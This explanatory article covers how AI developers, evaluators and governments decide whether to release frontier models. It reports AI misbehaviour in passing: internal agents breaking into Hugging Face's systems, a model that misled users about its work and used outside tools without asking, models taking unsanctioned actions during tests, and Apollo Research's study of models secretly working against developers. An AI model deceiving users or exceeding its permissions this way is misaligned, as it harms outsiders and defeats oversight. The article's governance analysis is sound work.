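# Deliberation before the release of general-purpose AI models

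## What is decided before a model is released

In pre-release deliberation, an AI developer, alone or with others, weighs reasons and evidence in a structured way before deciding whether to release a general-purpose AI model. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. Most of the argument is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Release means making a model available outside the developer, whether to a few partners, through a paid service or as a file that anyone can download.

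A developer can release a model to everyone, release it only to some users, add safeguards first, delay the release, or withhold the model. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations. In the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic said it had not made the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Partners used it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic later released another model in two forms. It described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that blocked work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. On 30 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing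 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

A developer can still run a model that it withholds from the public. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (programs in which a model acts on its own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Amodei has since called for risk assessments that also cover models used only inside the companies that build them. Developers therefore make at least one decision before the release decision, which is whether to let staff and automated agents use the model.

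The release decision is hard because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. A company that sells a translation program can list its uses and test each one. A language model can translate and correct grammar, but people can also use it for phishing and spam. Solaiman noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that people were still discovering new uses and misuses of such systems. Solaiman also argued that the developer probably understands the system best, but that tracing its effects on society takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has. Some effects may appear only after release, and it can then be hard to trace a harm to a particular system.

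A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets, and they make up most of the model. People who have downloaded them can copy them, run them on their own machines and pass them on.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman described a gradient of six options for releasing a system, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. Whether a developer can undo a release depends mostly on where the weights are.

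| Option | What people outside the developer get | Example | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to reverse, and every other option remains |
| Staged release | The system in steps, with time between them for research and monitoring | OpenAI's GPT-2 | It can stop before the next step; taking back an earlier one depends on its form |
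| Hosted access | A web page or chat window for typing requests and reading results | Midjourney | Yes |
| Access through an API, a connection for other software | The same, plus the means to build products and sometimes to adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

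With hosted and API access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. It can watch for risky behaviour, limit requests, close accounts or shut down the service. Solaiman wrote that when weights can be downloaded, misuse is difficult to track and users can more easily disable controls such as content filters. As a compromise, a developer may give the weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share files within their own circles, though it still creates a barrier to access.

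Even the reversible options can be only partly reversed. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Closing a user's account does not affect the messages or code the user has already produced with the model.

Closed release is not necessarily more responsible than open release. Openness lets outsiders audit and study a system, and it spreads power that otherwise collects in a few rich companies. Closed release makes risks easier to control but keeps that power concentrated. Staged release is an attempt to get some of the benefits of each. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months in 2019, while its own staff and outside partners studied possible harms. The pauses between stages have to be long enough for such research to produce findings. Solaiman estimates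 that substantial research on a system's technical and social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) later complicated the gradient by distinguishing release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost $200,000 or more, not including servers. A small model derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. A well-designed chat interface also makes a model, open or closed, usable by people with little technical skill, some of them malicious. A developer deciding whom to release a model to therefore has to consider price, hardware and ease of use as well as the formal terms of release.

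### Evaluation and deliberation

Evaluation measures a model's behavior, such as how well it writes software, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or whether it reports its own actions truthfully. Deliberation means weighing those results against other reasons and then making a choice. People easily confuse the two because developers publish long lists of test results beside their release decisions.

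OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Digital Trends reported that the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "laziness". But it also sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it would carry on without checking with them, even using outside tools and services where that could be risky. OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described as a "trade-off". Jain said this version "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). That report described a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, said the release was cancelled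 and the same base model would go into later versions of GPT-6.

The model was better on some measures and worse on others. More testing would have made each number more precise, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how many well-finished jobs make up for one false account of what the model did, and who should bear the risk.

A developer can settle part of this in advance by publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. This moves some of the judgement earlier but doesn't replace it. Anthropic stated that its decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so by its account something other than the framework's thresholds decided the matter. Readers disagreed about the statement in an online discussion, *anthropic is really pushing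 the frontier what do i think*. One reading was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter answered that Anthropic might have limited access because it had seen specific threats.

### Four dimensions of responsible innovation

If scores and thresholds do not settle whether to release a model, it helps to have an account of what good deliberation contains. The best-known account comes from outside AI. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, names four dimensions for governing new science and technology: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness.

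Anticipation is systematic work, before release, on what a model could do and cause. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a critical review of this literature, stress that it means exploring possibilities, unintended effects among them, and not making predictions. The methods vary, but a developer has to be able to answer a question like this: *what might people do with the model that we did not build it for, and what would happen if a great many of them did it?*

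Inclusion means giving people outside the developer a part in the deliberation, through anything from interviews to a formal assembly of citizens. Here the developer must ask: *who will live with the consequences of this release, and what have we heard from them that we did not already think?*

Reflexivity, or reflection, is the decision-makers' examination of their own assumptions, incentives and blind spots. A company in a race could ask itself, *would we read these results the same way if a competitor were not about to launch?* Genus and Stirling argue that private self-questioning is not enough, and they want reflexivity to be a public practice that many people share.

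Responsiveness is the ability and willingness to change, delay or cancel a release because of what was learned. To assess it, a developer can ask which finding would make it hold the model back and who has the authority to do so. A developer with no answer may do everything else well and still release the same model on the same day as if it had learned nothing.

EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, recommends a version that uses the verbs anticipate, reflect, engage and act, where "engage" corresponds to inclusion and "act" to responsiveness. EPSRC lets researchers decide how to apply it and accepts that in some cases detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of ten years of articles in the field's journal, lists both versions among dozens of related approaches and describes the central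 concept as contested.

Two of Genus and Stirling's criticisms matter for AI releases. They warn that responsible innovation can be reduced to deciding how to carry out a plan that powerful organisations have already adopted, with little attention to whether an alternative would be better. For an AI model, this would mean a long discussion of safeguards in which nobody may propose withholding the model. They also find that the responsible innovation literature does little to account for differences in power among participants. The four dimensions describe what a deliberation should involve, but not who makes the final decision.

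### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing of the decision is also a problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is apparent, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

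Early on, people know too little about a technology's harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Later they know more, but the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour around the technology, and groups that benefit from its continued use obstruct control. An AI developer is in the early position just before release. It can retrain the model, add filters to it or abandon it, and mostly bears the consequences itself, but it knows the model only from tests and use inside the company. A year later it may have learned a great deal from millions of users, some of whom have rebuilt their businesses around the model.

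The severity of the dilemma depends on how the model is released. A developer that hosts a model can, for a while, both observe how it is used and change it, although customers who depend on the service will resist its withdrawal. A developer that releases downloadable weights gives up most of its control just as people begin to gain experience with the model.

Collingridge proposed remedies other than simply trying harder to predict. Genus and Stirling list them, including several that writers on responsible innovation have neglected. One is to keep options open, so that society does not come to rely on any single technology. Others are to prefer technologies that still work tolerably when somebody makes a mistake, to manage how a technology becomes entrenched, and to make experts less dogmatic. Readers often reduce Collingridge's approach to corrigibility, which means continuing to look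 for errors and choosing the course on which people can most easily correct them. Corrigibility is an argument for releasing a model through hosted access rather than downloadable weights, and in small steps rather than large ones, so long as someone is watching for errors and is free to act on them.

### Four positions on who should decide

One position is to leave the decision to the developer, which knows the model best and can act quickly. A second is to have governments and external evaluators, organisations that test other developers' models, review the model before release, because a company should not be the sole judge of a product it is selling. A third is to include affected people and the wider public, because how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit, is a question of values, on which technical experts have no special authority. A fourth is to release the model in steps and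 learn from its use, because no group can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

Some developers combine these positions, which still differ on several questions. How much can anyone learn about a model before the public uses it? If the release turns out to be a mistake, can the developer correct it, and who is harmed in the meantime? Does the developer's knowledge of the model outweigh its interest in selling it? Who may stop a release when the participants disagree? A person who thinks that tests reveal little and that most mistakes are easy to correct will tend to favour release in steps. Someone who fears a single irreversible mistake will want a prior review by people who can block the release.

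## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each make the final decision about their own releases, and each has published a safety framework describing how it decides. These frameworks also contain much of the developers' argument for keeping the decision.

One argument is that a developer can know more about its model than outsiders can. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. This approximates what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and outsiders can run the same test only if the developer gives them such a version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for evidence that exists only inside the company. To judge whether a model could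 dangerously accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind can look at how much the model has sped up the company's own research, because it does not expect anyone else to get much more out of a model at that task.

A developer can also act on a finding at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused its own work with the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, after tests suggested that the model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. The pause was to last until stricter security controls were met. An outside body would first have had to learn of the test results.

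Some of the evidence is dangerous to share. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company redact its public risk reports to protect trade secrets and privacy, to obey the law, and to withhold information that people could use to cause harm. Since July 2026 Anthropic has promised to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests and safeguards a future model will need. It found its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid", which is a reason to rely on the judgement of people close to the work.

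Finally, developers have a reason to avoid mistakes because they can be held legally responsible for the results. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

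Liability is a weaker reason to leave the decision to the developer when it comes to the harms that the frameworks mainly address. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $1 million fine is negligible beside that, and no company can pay more in damages than it has.

The argument from developers' knowledge also has limits. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will get the model to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

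Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments were good enough. On that view, developers decide for now because no such third party exists.

### How the three companies decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but in September it was still judging models by the existing thresholds. These cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model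 at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

OpenAI begins a review when it plans a release that could plausibly cross a threshold and is not covered by its existing safeguards reports. A major change to an older model, such as publishing its weights, can also trigger one. Staff run automated tests with warning levels set in advance and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

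For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release. OpenAI asks the group to keep such demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The company's leadership makes the decision and can reject the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which is above the leadership, oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

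Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. It covers all the models Anthropic has released. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. Company experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

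The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop and deploy. The policy has no rule for cases where they disagree. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

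Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have gained enough capability to undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Releases to a few trusted testers may go ahead without a full assessment. Staff compare the model with Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and with lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. If the model reaches either level, they assess the risk that remains after safeguards. If it reaches a critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

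The release then waits until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind does not name this body, list its members or explain who could overrule it. The section on governance is three sentences long. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes other parts of the update but criticises this section as thin and the framework for depending on internal judgement.

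| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What starts a review | A release or major change that could cross a threshold | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | The first external release, or a large gain in capability |
| Documents | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report | Risk Report; separate analysis of a much stronger model | Assessment of remaining risk; safety case at a critical level |
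| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, usually some outsiders | Internal experts, outsiders as needed |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Role of the board | A committee oversees and can delay | Hears of the decision; must approve if it rests largely on others' risks | None specified |

OpenAI has the most detailed process for turning a test result into a recommendation, and Anthropic is the clearest about who decides. Google DeepMind's framework specifies what evidence the company will gather, but not who is responsible for the decision.

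### How firmly the frameworks bind

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers. They adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who governs the process. For each developer, the researchers published a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

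Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a developer would score 54% if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion. So the benchmark was demanding, but developers could have scored far higher by copying one another's best practices.

The shortfall was largest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practice scored 75%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight companies described one barely or not at all. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The researchers often could not tell who had the final say or a veto, and they found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" and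 "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. They suggest that governance may have the most room for improvement because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

No developer scored 25% or more on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is prepared to accept. This matters if the developer decides alone, because a company that has not set a limit beforehand can call whatever risk remains after its existing safeguards acceptable.

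The researchers acknowledge that they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also took subjective judgement. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was the lead author of the proposal they based the criteria on, so the study measures developers against SaferAI's own idea of good practice. The study appeared before Anthropic's rewrite and before Google DeepMind added its governance section.

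A developer with sound habits and a short document would therefore score badly. This is only a partial defence, because outsiders have little else to judge the company by. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help outsiders hold them to account.

### The developer's interest in releasing

The main objection is that the developer has a financial interest in releasing the model. By the time a model is ready for review, its developer has paid to train it and can only gain customers by releasing it. Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". When it hires external reviewers for a Risk Report, it excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic, and individuals who have such an interest or close personal relationships with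 people there. Yet its chief executive, who would be excluded under the same rules, makes the release decision.

California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company's internal culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). When the developer makes the decision, outsiders may be unable to establish even whether the team that gathers the evidence still exists.

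However, developers have made decisions that cost them money. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. In August OpenAI stopped internal work as well as releases. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. So developers do not always put their commercial interest first. But much of this restraint followed a public break-in, and these cases do not show how often companies went ahead when a judge with nothing to gain would have refused.

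Developers can also rewrite the rules they decide under. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that with narrower promises. Stelling and colleagues had already found other commitments across the industry that had grown weaker without a clear justification. Some revisions add oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

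### When a rival does not apply the same safeguards

Anthropic narrowed its promise because of competition. It argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

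Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless competitors, when the pressure to release would be greatest. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

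A clause in OpenAI's framework says that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's release can raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

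Suppose a rival's model will explain how to attack a power station's control system. If OpenAI's model refuses, an attacker can use the rival's, so the refusal prevents few attacks but still hinders engineers who ask the same questions to defend the station. This argument for relaxing the refusal holds only while the rival's model stays available and is about as useful to the attacker as OpenAI's. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and the rival adds some a month later, OpenAI's model becomes the easier one to misuse.

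Google DeepMind's framework has no separate clause about rivals' releases. When the company assesses the risk of misuse, it can take into account what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the framework treats the added risk of the company's own release as probably low. Google DeepMind does not have to announce this reasoning or stay ahead of the rival. Its justification is that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards on models that could automate AI research. That is sensible, because a model can undermine its own developer regardless of what competitors have released.

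The argument about added risk is sound for a single release but becomes dangerous when every developer uses it. If each developer measures added risk against the others' safeguards, all of them can gradually relax their own, because the added risk looks small at each step. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening. OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than the rival prevents it from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI still measures itself against whichever developer is.

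These provisions also require a developer to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, whereas the case for letting it decide rests on how well it knows its own model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitive scenarios apply. It does, however, impose the strongest internal check of the three. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report when the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic has also found the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must explain how the comparison affected the assessment.

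### Using a model before release

As the Hugging Face breach showed, a model can harm outsiders before any release. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance what such systems can do. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

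OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the company had paused internal work on the model. OpenAI had acted quickly, as its defenders would expect, but it was still revising its safeguards for Critical models when it already had one.

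OpenAI has since added more safety procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee only "may" be involved in these decisions, so a decision to begin internal use need not go to either of them. The company also now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. In September, it proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that those guidelines do not cover internal or external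 deployment.

Anthropic relies more on explaining its decisions afterwards. Its Risk Reports must cover every model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any internal model whose risks from misbehaviour or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. If Anthropic concludes that such a model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion, by which time staff may already be using the model. If Anthropic decides to start using a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must describe how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

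On paper, Google DeepMind has the clearest requirement for advance approval. If a model reaches one of the levels for misbehaviour or automated research, high-risk internal use must wait until the governance function accepts the remaining risk. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own employees.

The public knows little about how any of these companies has applied such rules to a particular model, such as which staff and agents received it first, what evidence supported that decision, and who agreed to it. Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI. According to ITPro, it signed agreements in November with four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

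## The case for review by independent testers and governments

The executives who decide whether to release a model run companies that stand to profit from it. Supporters of external review want people without that interest to examine the evidence first, as happens in older industries. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* made the comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. If a manufacturer exaggerated the strength of its doors, people could soon check the claim against the regulator's measurements. But American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator does not approve each car before it goes on sale. The comparison therefore supports independent measurement and publication better than it supports a government veto.

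Governments also have security information that developers lack. A developer can measure how well a model finds security flaws in common software, but it cannot easily learn which of those flaws remain open in a military network or how close a hostile group is to exploiting them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that early access lets the government learn what new models can do and helps it protect the economy and critical infrastructure. An agency that learns of a dangerous capability a month before a model's release can tell hospitals and power companies to update their systems.

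Developers have their own advantage in knowledge. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up". A good review needs both sides' knowledge, so reviewers need a great deal of help from the company they are checking.

Many specialists favour such reviews. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks to judge 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment are effective, which put audits among the three most popular measures. However, the sample was small, and the survey recorded experts'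 expectations rather than the results of actual audits. Experts who consider audits effective may also not want auditors to have the power to stop a release.

### How an outside test runs

An external evaluator first agrees with the developer on which model it will get, for how long, with what tools, and what it may publish afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary agreements of this kind. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on the developer's consent. AP noted that the large AI companies can limit these organisations' access and do without their evaluations.

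The most limited form of access is the API connection that customers use, which shows what an ordinary user could get from the model but little about why it behaves as it does. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 give outsiders much more access. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and can question the staff involved, ITPro reported. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A third evaluator, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

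Evaluators can test a version without safeguards, like the one OpenAI's staff test, to learn what the model can do, or the version meant for customers to learn whether the safeguards work. A developer may also keep training the model after handing over a copy, in which case the evaluator has tested a slightly different model from the one the public receives.

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December 2026, shows both the value of such testing and the need to read its results carefully. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the network's defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the designers did not plant a route of attack. The model started on a machine connected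 to the network, without a login for the company's systems. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier simulated networks.

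Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services too easily. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

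AISI shared its findings with the Prime Minister before publication, and the NCSC used them to advise British organisations to revisit their security, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter protections against dangerous cybersecurity requests. The report came out about two weeks after the model went on sale. AISI's report on an early joint test with its American counterpart, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is dated 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. A developer can use test results in its decision before the public sees them, and sometimes outsiders cannot learn whether a test took place. When a member of parliament asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, the minister answered that the government gives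 no running commentary on testing, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Evaluators often have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week before a launch. Two years earlier, testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The tests also take longer to run than they used to. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace on Zero Energy, six consecutive runs would take more than ten days. Evaluators can run them in parallel, but people still have to read the records, find errors such as the router setting, and repeat the affected runs.

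Testing can also cause harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI disclosed in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. AISI said it had changed its procedures as a result. An independent evaluator needs containment as good as the developer's, because it handles the same model, often with fewer safeguards switched on.

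### The United States from agreements to an executive order

US government testing began with voluntary agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The institute's testing unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that no new law was needed, because the government could identify threats if companies shared models with new capabilities a few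 weeks before release.

The administration wanted something more formal after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April. President Trump called off the signing of a first executive order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, but signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The online commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* found the order almost identical to a leaked earlier draft, except that it gave the government 30 days of access instead of 90.

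The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to create a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The process will assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate.

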